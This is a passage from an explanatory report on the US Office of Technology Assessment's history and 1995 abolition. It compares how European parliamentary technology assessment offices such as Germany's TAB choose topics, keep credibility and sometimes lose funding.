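The Act made it the OTA's "basic function" to provide "early indications" of what a technology might do. The academy's panel had considered a programme of grants to outsiders "indispensable" to such early warning. The grants would pay for studies that nobody in government had requested. The panel thought officials would otherwise keep looking at problems they already knew about.

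The Act gave outsiders little chance to do this work. Daddario's 1967 bill would have given the public all five seats on the board. Later versions gave it seven seats, then six, then four, and the Brooks amendment left it with none. The Senate added an advisory council to compensate, but the council could review the OTA's plans and findings only "upon request by the Board".

The OTA started work properly in early 1974, with Daddario as its first director. At the first joint meeting of the board and the council, in January, some council members suggested subjects, such as environmental policy. Mosher, now vice-chairman of the board, reminded them that neither body made policy and that Congress "would immediately rebel" if the office seemed to. The staff instead asked congressional committees what they wanted.

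Two weeks later the board chose its first study. Senator Edward Kennedy, the chairman, wanted help for his own health subcommittee, which had heard drug manufacturers and government experts contradict each other about generic drugs. The plan had been to consult the council first, but the council was not due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and Daddario agreed to go ahead without it.

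The subject was reasonable, and a committee that asks for a study has some reason to read it. But the dispute was already before Congress, so a study could hardly serve as an early warning. Kunkle finds that this became the pattern, with committee chairs and the board picking the subjects and outside experts advising on them afterwards. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned in 1975 because the board had sidelined the council.

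None of this followed from the case against giving assessors power. The academy's panel had wanted assessors to decide what to study, but not which technologies people could use. Congress gave the OTA no power over the use of technologies and also kept most of the choice of topics for itself. When the second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities in the late 1970s, the board disliked it, and he left after about a year. His successor surveyed committees each year about what they needed. The EU's scientific panel has more freedom to choose its subjects than the OTA's director had, because it can prepare an alert without a request.

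## Why did Congress abolish the Office of Technology Assessment?

Congress closed the OTA in 1995 mainly because a new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own budget, and few members depended on the office. Critics also called the office redundant, slow and biased. Each charge was partly true, but critics had been making them for a decade or more while Congress kept funding the office. The decision was close enough that a handful of senators could have reversed it.

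### Finding a safe role

When Daddario resigned in 1977, critics accused Senator Kennedy of trying to give the job to Ellis Mottur, a longtime Kennedy assistant who had become a manager at the OTA. Mottur withdrew and later left the office. The job went to Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist. He wanted the office to bring Congress facts and ideas from outside, including from citizens' groups such as the Sierra Club, and his list of priorities was a step in that direction. Kunkle writes that the office came close to elimination under Peterson. He left to run the National Audubon Society, a conservation group.

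By then the complaints had reached the senators who set the office's budget. In March 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the responsible subcommittee, said colleagues kept telling him that the OTA's studies were mediocre, duplicated other agencies' work and ended up in a warehouse. Some contracts had also run over budget, which the office attributed to changes in the studies' scope. As a counterpoint, the Congressional Research Service cites a 1978 House subcommittee report, which found that no other agency in Congress could do the OTA's job.

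John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran the office from 1979 until 1993, when he became President Clinton's science adviser. Many insiders thought he was the office's last chance when he took over. He ended the cost overruns, and under him the office endorsed no bills and presented itself as a source of advice available to committees on request. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, an essay on whether Congress should revive the OTA, reports that the project credited this largely to the office avoiding firm stands on policy.

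In his book *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that many of the OTA's studies dealt with Kennedy's special concerns and always agreed with his views. The claim about topics is plausible, since Kennedy had chaired the board and the office's first study was for his subcommittee. Choosing topics for one senator can tilt an office's work even if every finding is sound. But Lambro's book appeared only a year after Gibbons arrived, so most of the work it criticised must have predated his reforms.

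### The missile defence study

Gibbons's policy met its hardest test in 1984, when the OTA published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against ballistic missiles that President Reagan had announced the year before. Carter doubted that the shield would work as claimed. The administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets, a charge that did not hold up. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory also disputed the study's technical accuracy. Gibbons chose three analysts to review the study, who praised it and told him not to withdraw it.

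The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the three reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defence from the start. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, published that November, it accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. But it also said that the office performed an important function and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies. Heritage worried most about work that the OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed, and it called for a thorough congressional review of the office.

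The quarrel shows that neutrality does little to protect an assessor when the facts themselves are in dispute. An assessor can decline to say whether Congress should pay for a missile shield, but if a president has promised that the shield will work, a finding that it probably won't is still damaging. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, defended the study in 2016, saying that the technology clearly wouldn't work as claimed and that the office had therefore reported this.

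Kunkle finds that the OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. It can't have dropped missile defence at once, because in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, was still calling its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Yet Congress did not punish the office. It raised the legal limit on the OTA's staff from 139 to 143 for the 1985 fiscal year, when Republicans controlled the Senate. Adjusted for inflation, the office's budget peaked in 1992.

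### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in forty years. Within weeks, Republican leaders said they intended to eliminate the OTA. Robert Walker, the incoming chair of the House science committee, said that if the office stayed, its studies would have to become shorter-term and more useful to the committees that write spending bills. The House then failed to appoint its six members of the OTA's board, leaving only the six senators to oversee the office during the fight over its future.

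The office was small. Its last full budget was about $22 million, and the law limited it to 143 employees, but Representative Henry Hyde spoke of 190 jobs in the 1995 debate. The Congressional Research Service found that the office reported 143 staff every year from 1985 to 1991, then 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, probably because it began to count contractors. Hyde's figure probably included contractors too.

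In June 1995 the House took up the bill to fund Congress for the next year. The committee's version gave the OTA no money. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to save it, and Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed changing Fazio's amendment to give the office $15 million and move it into the Library of Congress.

| Date in 1995 | Who decided | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
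| 21 June | House | Whether to change Fazio's amendment as Houghton proposed | Yes, 228 to 201 |
| 21 June | House | Whether to add the changed amendment to the bill | No, 213 to 214 (later cancelled) |
| 22 June | House | The same question again | Yes, 220 to 204 |
| 20 July | Senate | Whether to keep the office's functions, with $15 million | No, 54 to 45 |
| 27 July | Negotiators from both chambers | What the final bill should do | Close the office |

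*Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics newsletter, reports that Democrats protested after the one-vote defeat that Republican leaders had ignored two Democratic members trying to vote. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, said the next day that the vote had been entirely proper. But he admitted that many members, especially Republicans who had backed Houghton, felt they had been unfairly denied a victory. The leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again.

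Before the new vote, Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, told the House that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment. He also warned that the amendment would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and prevent it from cataloguing a quarter of its new holdings. The House adopted it anyway, with 220 votes in favour. Some of those votes must have come from Republicans, since the House had only a little over 200 Democrats.

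The Congressional Research Service's history of the OTA wrongly states that the amendment to move the office did not pass. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists the 220 members who voted for it and records that the House agreed to it. The history itself quotes a Senate committee report that describes the amendment as adopted. The mistake may come from the previous day's cancelled vote.

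The Senate was less friendly. Ernest Hollings, the Democrat who had been impatient for the OTA to start its first study in 1974, now led the attempt to save it, and two of his five co-sponsors, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, were Republicans. Their amendment would have given the office $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned its merger with the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Government Printing Office. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported that the amendment lost by nine votes. If five senators had changed sides, it would have passed, and both chambers would have backed a $15 million office.

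House and Senate negotiators had to reconcile a House bill that kept the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with a Senate bill that closed it. They chose closure, according to AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995), and each chamber could then only accept or reject the whole bill. President Clinton vetoed it for a reason unrelated to the OTA, saying that Congress shouldn't take care of its own business before the people's. The same text soon became law in another bill. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the OTA, so the office still exists in law, but without money or staff.

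### Why this office, and why then?

Packard praised the OTA's work, but his main argument for closing it was that the GAO and the Congressional Research Service both had scientists who could do the same thing. There was some overlap, but the Senate committee that voted to close the office also opposed moving its functions to the Congressional Research Service, because the two worked so differently that a merger would substantially harm the service. It is hard to see how the service could have been duplicating the OTA's work if it could not safely take it over. The GAO was a doubtful substitute too, since its people were mostly auditors. Some members had also raised the duplication objection in 1972, before the office existed, so it does not explain why Congress acted in 1995.

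Slowness was a fairer complaint. Studies usually took 18 months to two years, and both supporters and critics said that some arrived after Congress had decided, a point Walker repeated in 2001. The office partly made up for this with briefings, testimony and shorter papers. But Packard also named the National Academy of Sciences as a replacement, and its studies averaged 18 months too, often after six to nine months of contract negotiations. The OTA probably lost some support because it was slow, but members who cared mainly about speed would not have turned to the academy.

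The charge of bias is harder to judge, because members who distrusted the office had little reason to say so once they could cite savings instead. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society, argued that belief in the OTA's bias was the main reason Republicans opposed reviving it. That belief may well have made Republican leaders more willing to close the office. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some Republicans voted to save the office and Packard himself called its service invaluable. The fiercest accusations also came in the 1980s, when Congress was letting the office grow.

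The budget argument fits the timing best. In the Congressional Record (1995) for 22 June, Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, said that the House should "lead by example" by cutting its own spending before asking others to make sacrifices. He listed the OTA's closure among the bill's cuts, along with a House parking lot and free calendars, although the House had voted that afternoon to keep a smaller OTA.

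Closing the office saved little money. Its budget was about 1.3% of the $1.7 billion House bill. Fazio noted that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than the OTA's entire budget. The committee's version also raised spending on the Botanic Garden from about $3 million to $10 million. The Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September puts the cost of closing the office at $6.1 million, including severance pay. (The Congressional Research Service counts only $3.6 million in new funding, so the rest may have been left over from the year before.) Using the higher figure, closing the OTA saved about $9 million in its first year compared with Houghton's plan. The House bill cut the GAO by $56 million, more than twice the OTA's budget, but closing the OTA let Congress say that it had abolished an entire agency of its own.

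Congress was looking for something to close as a symbolic saving, and the OTA's lack of a constituency helps explain why Congress chose it. Ordinary members, unlike committee chairs, could not request studies from the office. The Democratic chairs who had been its main customers in the House all lost their posts in January 1995. Outside Congress, few voters knew what the OTA did. AIP warned in July that, without significant public support, an item as small as the OTA could disappear from the bill.

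### Why neutrality helped and then did not

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains the OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival, rather than by the usual reasons of professional norms or protection from politics. The OTA had no such protection. It answered to both parties, both chambers and dozens of committees that disagreed with one another, and Congress voted on its budget every year. An adviser with one master can gain by telling him what he wants to hear, but if the OTA had done this, it would have angered others who also had a say over its budget. Its safest course was to give all of them work that none could easily call partisan.

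Unlike the OTA, the president's science advisers answered to one person. Some of them opposed Nixon's plans for a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner, and he abolished their committee in January 1973. At the OTA, too, Peterson tried to set his own agenda as director and left within about a year, whereas Gibbons avoided taking sides and stayed for fourteen years.

Bimber's theory explains how the OTA avoided making enemies, but it explains less well how the office might have gained defenders. Kunkle saw this dilemma in early 1995, before the votes. The OTA had earned its reputation for fairness by avoiding controversy, but an office that avoids controversy "risks becoming invisible", a phrase he took from the physicist Lewis Branscomb. If the OTA claimed to be more than an information service, Republicans would see it as meddling in industry, but if it claimed to be only that,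 they could ask why the Congressional Research Service shouldn't do the job.

This also helps explain why the duplication argument worked so well. In 1970 the head of what is now the Congressional Research Service told Congress that his staff could carry out technology assessments more cheaply than a new agency, but warned that they had no experience of defending controversial studies in public. By 1995 the OTA was avoiding most controversies, so this reason for a separate office was much weaker.

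The Cato Unbound essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party, but this seems doubtful. The Democrats were the party most likely to support it, and they had just lost control of both chambers. An openly Democratic OTA would have had more passionate defenders in 1995, but it would probably have lost Houghton, Hyde and the other Republicans whose votes it needed in the House.

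### Would binding power have saved it?

The House's next vote after rescuing the OTA suggests one answer. Members voted 260 to 159 to give an extra $1.1 million to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation. They took the money from a centre for American folklore in the Library of Congress, even though several members praised its collections.

The Budget Office needed the money because Congress had just given the office's estimates legal effect. Under a law passed that March, it had to estimate what new bills would cost state and local governments. If a bill would cost them more than $50 million in a year, a member could raise a point of order, a formal objection to considering the bill. The House could still go ahead, but only after it had considered the cost separately. This is close to the third of the five degrees of force, a duty to open a procedure or hold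 a vote. Tom Davis, a Virginia Republican, warned that without the money the law would "have no teeth".

Congress could abolish the OTA without stalling any bill or causing a committee to miss a required step. Bimber similarly wrote that the office's role in policymaking was less formalised than those of its sister agencies. A rule that made its studies a fixed part of the process, for example by requiring committees to reply to them, might have given members a practical reason to keep the office.

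The comparison has limits, because the Budget Office was already central to the yearly budget and the new majority had written the law that created its extra work. Its estimates also suit a trigger unusually well. Members can compare a dollar figure with a threshold, and the office can produce that figure while a committee is still working on a bill. An OTA study could take two years, so the old complaint about slowness would have become much more serious if OTA's work had been able to hold up legislation.

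Stronger powers would probably have ended the office sooner. Suppose the missile defence study had automatically suspended the programme's funding in 1984 until Congress voted to restore it. The administration was willing to accuse the OTA of exposing secrets over a paper with no legal effect. It would have had far more reason to attack an office that could stop the programme, and it had a Republican Senate to help. Congress might have repealed the power rather than close the office, but in such a fight it could easily have done both. Congress might never have created an office with that much power, given how hard the OTA's supporters had to work in 1972 to promise that it would have none.

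So a limited procedural role might have helped the OTA, while a power to halt technologies would have made its abolition more likely. This conclusion rests on one office in one legislature, and the 1995 votes were close enough that luck may have mattered as much as the office's design.

### The work moves, but the office does not return

After closing the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress at first turned to the National Academies, but its requests to them soon fell back to their usual level. In 2001 it began to restore some of the office's work by telling the GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. The GAO studied whether fingerprints and other biometric measurements could help secure the border, drew on 35 outside experts and reported in November 2002. Congress began funding this work regularly in 2008.

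The GAO published only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, fewer than one a year. They included two on AI, one about using machine learning to develop drugs. In 2019 the GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with plans to grow from 49 people to as many as 140. The GAO is better protected from abolition than the OTA was, because Congress needs it for many other things. But by 2020 Congress had still not written technology assessment into the GAO's statute, and instead gave its instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills.

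Attempts to bring back the OTA itself began in 2001, when Holt introduced a bill to give it $20 million a year. The bill had 87 co-sponsors but never reached a vote. In 2016 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, proposed only $2.5 million to restart the office, and the House rejected the proposal by 179 to 223. Supporters came closest in 2019, when the House passed a bill with $6 million for the office, but the final law left the money out. That October the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study that Congress had ordered, recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. The study did not evaluate reviving the OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, told Congress that he did not think reviving the office would be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to do it for 25 years.

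Takano and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had introduced matching bills that September to revive the office and change how it worked. Any member of Congress could have requested a study, and staff could have given quick advice without waiting for the board. These changes addressed the OTA's narrow base and its slowness. Congress could still have ignored the office's findings under the bills. Neither became law, and by 2026 Congress had not reopened the office.

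## How do European parliamentary offices keep their credibility?

European parliamentary offices keep their credibility mainly by letting politicians from every party choose the questions while limiting their influence over the answers. A *parliamentary office* is a technology assessment body that serves a legislature, from inside or outside parliament. Germany's office separates choosing the questions from answering them most strictly, and it has lasted 35 years under governments of different parties. But Denmark and Flanders stopped funding offices with good reputations, so a reputation for fairness does not by itself keep an office open.

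Several of these offices took the OTA as their model. Members of the German parliament visited it in 1974, and a Dutch member of parliament proposed something similar in 1975. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) puts the OTA at ten to fifteen times the size of the average European office. None of the European offices can oblige a government to act on a finding, and neither could the OTA.

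### Five designs

In France, members of parliament write the assessments themselves. Parliament created its office, OPECST, by a unanimous vote in 1983, after debates on nuclear power, space and cable television had convinced members that they could not judge the government's plans. One or more members lead each study, hold hearings and write the report, with help from parliamentary staff and sometimes a group of outside experts. The founders had considered letting scientists do the analysis and politicians draw the conclusions, but decided this would not work because drawing policy conclusions from scientific results is political and requires detailed knowledge of the subject.

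The European Parliament's office, STOA, began as an 18-month trial in 1987. A panel of members chooses subjects from requests by committees and colleagues, but research groups outside the parliament carry out the studies under contract.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) spent its first three years outside Parliament, as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Its founders always meant it to become part of Parliament. Both Houses took over its funding in 1992 and made it permanent in 2000, so Parliament could see POST's work before paying for it. A small staff writes short briefings, and outside specialists review the drafts.

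An outside research institute runs Germany's office, TAB, for the Bundestag under contract. The Dutch equivalent, the Rathenau Instituut, is less closely tied to parliament. The education ministry founded and funds it, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences houses it. The minister appoints the board, but the sitting members nominate the candidates. The institute sets its own two-year work programme, which the minister has to pass on to both chambers, according to the ministry's memo *Aanbieding werkprogramma Rathenau Instituut aan Eerste en Tweede Kamer*.

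| Office | Who picks topics | Who pays | Who chooses the leadership | Who clears a report | Does it recommend policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, France | Members of parliament | Parliament | Members of parliament | Its own members | Yes |
| STOA, European Parliament | The panel of members | Parliament | Parliament | The panel | It sets out options |
| POST, UK | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Parliament | Parliament | The office, after outside review | No |
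| TAB, Germany | The research committee, by consensus | Parliament | The contractor, in consultation with the research committee | The research committee | Rarely; it sets out options |
| Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands | The institute | The education ministry | The minister, who appoints the board | The institute | Yes |

The office where elected politicians write the reports and the office outside parliament recommend policies most freely. Staff who work directly for members mostly present options without recommending one, probably because a recommendation from parliament's own advisers could look like parliament's position.

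Ganzevles and colleagues think it is misleading to call the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices independent. Researchers have often used the label because the offices sit outside parliament, but all three depend on government money. In Norway the government also appoints all 15 board members, although the national research council supervises the office to keep ministers at a distance.

To compare the offices, Ganzevles and colleagues asked them to rate the involvement of four groups: parliament, government, science and technology, and society. For each of nine equally weighted aspects of their work, such as funding, choice of topics and review of drafts, the offices divided 100% among the four groups. Any combination of the groups could dominate an office, which gives 15 possible patterns, but the offices fell into only five. Parliament dominates in France, parliament and science share control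 in Germany and Britain, and all four groups play a substantial part in the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland.

These groupings are fairly loose. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est 2012), the longer study behind the 2014 article, groups STOA with the German and British offices, whereas the article groups it with the French one. However the offices are grouped, one that leaves parliament's control usually needs another funder, and that funder can also cut off its money.

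### How Germany divides the work

The Bundestag argued for about 16 years over whether to create TAB. Employers feared a bureaucracy that would hold back innovation. The Greens feared an office that would help win public acceptance for new technologies without examining their risks. They and the Social Democrats favoured larger bodies, with 40 to 50 researchers. In 1989 the majority chose the Christian Democrats' plan for a small unit, which the other parties accepted as the lowest common denominator. In 2012 the office had eight scientists.

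The Bundestag puts the contract to run TAB out to tender every five years, and the same institute in Karlsruhe has won it every time since 1990. The institute belonged to the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre then and is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. A large research organisation has its own interests in what parliament hears about technology, so the contract frees TAB's head from the organisation's instructions. Grunwald (2026), who heads TAB, explains in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that this should stop the operator from using TAB to lobby for itself. He knows the arrangement well but is not a neutral judge of it.

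TAB's subjects come from politicians. About every 18 months, all committees and party groups can propose topics. They now usually send 40 to 50 requests, but TAB has the staff and money for only about 12 projects. It checks which questions researchers could answer, merges some of them and proposes a list. A group of rapporteurs, one from each party in the Bundestag, prepares the decision, and the research committee then has to agree on the list by consensus.

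Grunwald says the consensus rule stops the majority from suppressing the minority's requests. Although the rule also lets the majority block any topic it dislikes, it probably protects the minority because the parties agree on a whole list at once. The governing parties need the opposition's consent to get their own topics approved, so the opposition can ask for some of its topics in return.

Grunwald also credits consensus with sparing TAB the party-political failures of the OTA. Consensus does address one complaint about the OTA, that it chose too many subjects to suit Senator Kennedy, because a German committee chair could not fill TAB's programme with personal concerns unless every other party agreed. But under TAB's rules the governing parties could also have stopped a study like the OTA's on missile defence before it began, and the office would then have avoided a fight only because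 it had not studied the subject.

Once the committee has chosen a topic, TAB's scientists run the study. TAB's head is responsible for the accuracy of the results and alone chooses the staff. The office commissions papers from outside experts, combines their findings and describes several possible courses of action with their consequences. When the committee approves the report, it confirms only that TAB has done what it was asked to do. Members then debate what to do about the findings. The French founders thought this division of labour unworkable.

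### One study from request to publication

A study of power cuts shows how well the division holds. In 2008 four members of the Bundestag's internal affairs committee, each from a different party group, wanted to know what a long, widespread blackout would do to Germany. A recent review of disaster planning had shown that nobody had worked this out. Their committee backed the request unanimously, the research committee commissioned the study in June, and TAB started work in October.

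TAB began with a preliminary study, partly to find out what data it could get. Private companies owned about 80% of the infrastructure, and some refused to describe their emergency plans, citing business secrets. Deutsche Telekom did not supply the information TAB wanted on telecommunications disaster planning, so the researchers got it with help from the federal office for information security.

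TAB then settled the scope with the spokesman for the four members. The study would cover telecommunications, transport, water, food, health care, finance and prisons. It would not look closely at the possible causes of a blackout, and it would leave out the dangers at nuclear power stations. The planners thought reliable data on the stations' emergency plans would be almost impossible to get. They also expected any mention of nuclear safety to draw attention away from everything else, because Germany was already arguing about whether to give up nuclear power.

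TAB spent €160,000 on outside expertise and showed its draft to ministries and agencies. A federal election delayed the report somewhat, and several of the interested members lost their seats. TAB completed the report in December 2010 and concluded that many people would die after just a few days without power.

The report was with the rapporteurs in March 2011 when an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. German newspapers and magazines obtained the report before the committee approved it. Some used it to warn against giving up nuclear power too quickly, and others to argue that local networks running on renewable energy would help the country recover from a blackout.

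All the rapporteurs endorsed the report in general, but one wanted it to say more about the benefits of renewables and to draw conclusions for an energy law then under revision. Another strongly objected, so the committee's chairwoman had to call an extra meeting. TAB offered to reword a few "critical sentences", and everyone agreed. The committee approved the report in April 2011 and discussed it at a public meeting in May, for which about 90 people registered.

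The division of labour mostly held. According to Ganzevles and van Est, the rapporteurs forced no substantial change to the content. But they did get some of the wording changed, although in theory they had no say over how TAB presented its findings. Because approval required everyone's consent, a single rapporteur could hold up the report over a few sentences. The case study relies mainly on an interview with TAB's deputy director, who managed the project, and the member who objected might have described the changes differently.

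The study took 34 months from commission to approval, longer than the OTA's studies usually took. Research took up most of that time, and the quarrel at the end can have added only weeks. The selection process can cause longer delays. In the round that began in 2010, TAB and the committee took three to four months to narrow 64 proposals to a list of priorities. A question that arises just after a round may have to wait more than a year for the next one.

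Over the past ten years, TAB has introduced shorter formats to give members faster answers, and it needs these formats for AI. EPTA, the network of European parliamentary offices, lists a project on the potential and risks of AI agents among TAB's current work on its *Organisational rules* page. If that project took as long as the blackout study, much of the report would describe agents no longer in use.

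The larger drawback of consensus was that it made the study less pointed. Germany was arguing about nuclear power when the report came out, but TAB had agreed in 2008 or 2009 not to examine nuclear power stations. Ganzevles and van Est acknowledge that the consensus rule may lead TAB to avoid the most contentious topics. Careful balance also makes reports less newsworthy. A representative of an environmental group told their researchers that the media prefer clear political positions, but also thought TAB's distance from public debate protected it from lobbying.

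The Bundestag makes sure its members at least come across TAB's work. It issues the major reports as official parliamentary papers, and the committees chosen to comment have to put them on their agendas and report back, though a committee may reply only that it has taken note. The requirement resembles a duty to open a procedure, except that it falls on parliament rather than the government.

### How much of the praise comes from the offices?

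Much of the published evidence on these offices comes from people who work for them. Their staff wrote much of *TA Practices in Europe*, and the offices supplied the scores for the 2014 comparison, though outside partners checked those scores. Each of the 17 institutions surveyed in TAB's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe* wrote its own chapter. Insiders know how an office works, but they have little reason to publish doubts about it while parliament decides its budget.

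Some outsiders praise TAB too. The environmental representative called its reports the only "non-biased source" in the fierce German debate over genetic engineering, and a science journalist spoke of their "innate neutrality". Both worked in fields where many sources have something to sell or oppose, so their trust is some evidence of TAB's credibility. But the chapter on TAB, which staff from its parent institute helped to write, quotes only a few people from outside the office and parliament.

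Formal evaluations of these offices are only partly independent. The European Parliament vice-president responsible for STOA evaluates it at least once every five-year term. In 2014 neither Britain nor France had a formal procedure for evaluating its office. The Bundestag praised TAB's consensus rule in a 2010 review, but it had designed and funded the office itself. The Dutch government has the Rathenau Instituut evaluated every five years. According to the institute's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the education ministry, which funds the institute, commissioned the latest evaluation in 2024.

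Politicians' actions are better evidence of TAB's credibility than anyone's statements about it. The Social Democrats and Greens had both wanted a different kind of office in the 1980s, but when they won a majority in the Bundestag in 1998, they left TAB as it was. Members also keep asking for three or four times as many studies as it can carry out, and in 2023 they renewed its mandate unanimously. They may value TAB partly because it rarely embarrasses them, and requests cost them nothing. Still, parties that thought the office favored their opponents would probably not keep renewing it.

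Long survival is weaker evidence, because an office can last for decades and then lose its funding within a few months.

### Denmark: cut by its founders

Three opposition parties, the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and the Socialist People's Party, created the Danish Board of Technology in 1985 by outvoting a minority government. The Board became known for its consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes its own conclusions about a technology.

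At first, a parliamentary committee supervised the Board. Denmark's constitution separates parliament from the executive, and lawmakers took this to mean that parliament should not have institutions directly attached to it. A new law in 1995 therefore abolished the committee and placed the Board administratively under the science ministry. In 2001 a new right-wing government listed the Board for closure. Parliament saved it, but it lost a substantial part of its budget.

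The three founding parties were in government when the Board lost its grant in November 2011. They took its yearly 10 million kroner (about €1.3 million) to help pay for the 1 billion kroner they wanted to add to the research budget. The research spokespeople of every party in parliament signed the agreement.

The government's stated reason was that it wanted the money for research. Hennen and Nierling's *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* reports that the ministry did not regard the Board's work as research. The government did not cite bias or poor work, and nobody evaluated the Board before the decision.

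The suspected reasons for the cut have more to do with how little parliament used the Board. Danish politics had hardened into left and right blocs over the previous decade, and members were less interested in advice that might help them find common ground. They requested far fewer of the parliamentary hearings the Board used to organise, so they saw less of the Board. Its director, Lars Klüver, said before the cut that the Board did not always see parliament as the most important actor. This made sense for an organisation that also served citizens and local governments, but it meant fewer members of parliament had a reason to defend the grant. Hennen and Nierling also mention the view that the Board's public profile was too low.

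The Board had many supporters. Because it had been created by law, the government needed a new law to close it, so ministers had to hold a public consultation. Of the 111 replies, 100 criticised the decision and one supported it. The Board's own staff report these figures, but universities, employers, trade unions and the journals *Nature* and *Science* also criticised the decision. The government did not restore the grant, but it let the Board become a private foundation in June 2012, with about €1 million to cover the change and expected early losses.

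Politicians can't abolish the foundation, but it has to find paying clients. The Board had earned about as much from outside projects as from its grant, so losing the grant cut its expected turnover by half, to €1.4 million. The network of European offices now lists the foundation as an associate member without a vote.

### Flanders: closed with its safeguards in place

The Flemish institute, later called the Institute Society and Technology, had most of the protections that its German counterpart has. The Flemish Parliament, which legislates for the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, created it by a unanimous vote in 2000. All parties shared half the seats on its board in proportion to their strength, and experts from research institutes and advisory councils held the other half. The institute worked inside the parliament building. After its first five years, three independent academics judged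 that its work was good and that nobody else was doing it.

In November 2010 the parliament set up a working group of politicians to decide what to do with the institute and two other bodies attached to parliament. The Green member left in May 2011, complaining that the group was rushing towards closure. On 24 October 2011 the parliament's leadership decided, with the approval of every party except the Greens, to close the institute at the end of 2012.

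The Flemish Parliament's stated reason for closing the institute was that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better. The institute's former director later said politicians felt that researchers elsewhere were already doing its work. American politicians had made the same case against the OTA in 1995, but in Flanders the academics' evaluation contradicted it. In Hennen and Nierling's account of the two European closures, the Flemish Parliament closed an office because it did research, whereas the Danish ministry cut one because it did not.

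People who knew the institute suspected other reasons. The 2009 election had moved Flanders to the right and put budget cuts on the agenda. Social democrats and Greens had been the institute's main advocates, and some politicians still associated it with them, although all parties sat on its board. But the social democrats voted to close it too, so partisanship can't be the whole explanation.

Members of parliament had also shown little interest in some of its work. The same month the working group was set up, the institute held a large technology festival on digital inclusion, or helping people who struggle to use computers and the internet. Fewer than five members came to anything on the main festival days, although the events were in their own building. One of the institute's staff acknowledges in *TA Practices in Europe* that the timing may make readers wonder whether the festival contributed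 to the closure, but says there was no direct connection.

The Flemish Parliament first planned to hand the advisory work to a committee of politicians and scientists like the one in Catalonia. The Catalan committee had no budget. In 2008 it had asked scientific institutions for three reports on a proposal to ban genetically modified crops, which the Catalan parliament did not publish. Campaigners for the ban obtained the reports, put them online with their own comments, and dismissed all but one as biased. The Flemish Parliament soon dropped its plan, and in July 2012 the Flemish government decided to move the research to VITO, a public institute that develops new technologies.

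The former director concluded that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". The OTA also lacked committed defenders in 1995. The Flemish institute had cross-party control and a good evaluation, so these safeguards alone can't explain why TAB survives. TAB differs in that members request each of its projects. Ganzevles and van Est report that its staff see this as a great advantage because someone is always waiting for the result. Both closed offices put more effort into reaching the public, but that doesn't make closure inevitable, since the Dutch and Norwegian offices do it too and are still running.

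### The offices in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the education minister sent the Dutch institute's annual report to parliament, as the institute's founding decree requires, according to the covering letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The report describes a newer worry about independence. The institute's board discussed Europe's reliance on large technology companies, most of them American, and found that the institute's own computer systems were vulnerable too. The institute is talking to the Royal Academy about becoming less dependent. An office that advises parliament on digital technology has good reason not to rely too heavily on the companies it studies.

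Grunwald writes that the rise of populist parties has harmed parliamentary technology assessment in some European countries, though he does not name them. He has seen no such effect so far on TAB, his office at the German Bundestag, but still calls such offices fragile. After each election, 60% to 80% of Bundestag committee members are new, and most of them have never heard of TAB, so it has to introduce itself and win trust again. Its current five-year mandate dates from 2023.

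## Does advice change what governments do?

Expert advice regularly changes what legislators know and sometimes how they see an issue, but it rarely produces a law by itself. A duty to respond makes advice harder to ignore. British ministers have had to respond to their advisers on climate change since 2008. They have followed the advice closely on long-term targets, but much less closely on the policies needed to meet them. There would be little reason to risk binding governments if advice alone reliably changed what they do.

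### From knowledge to law

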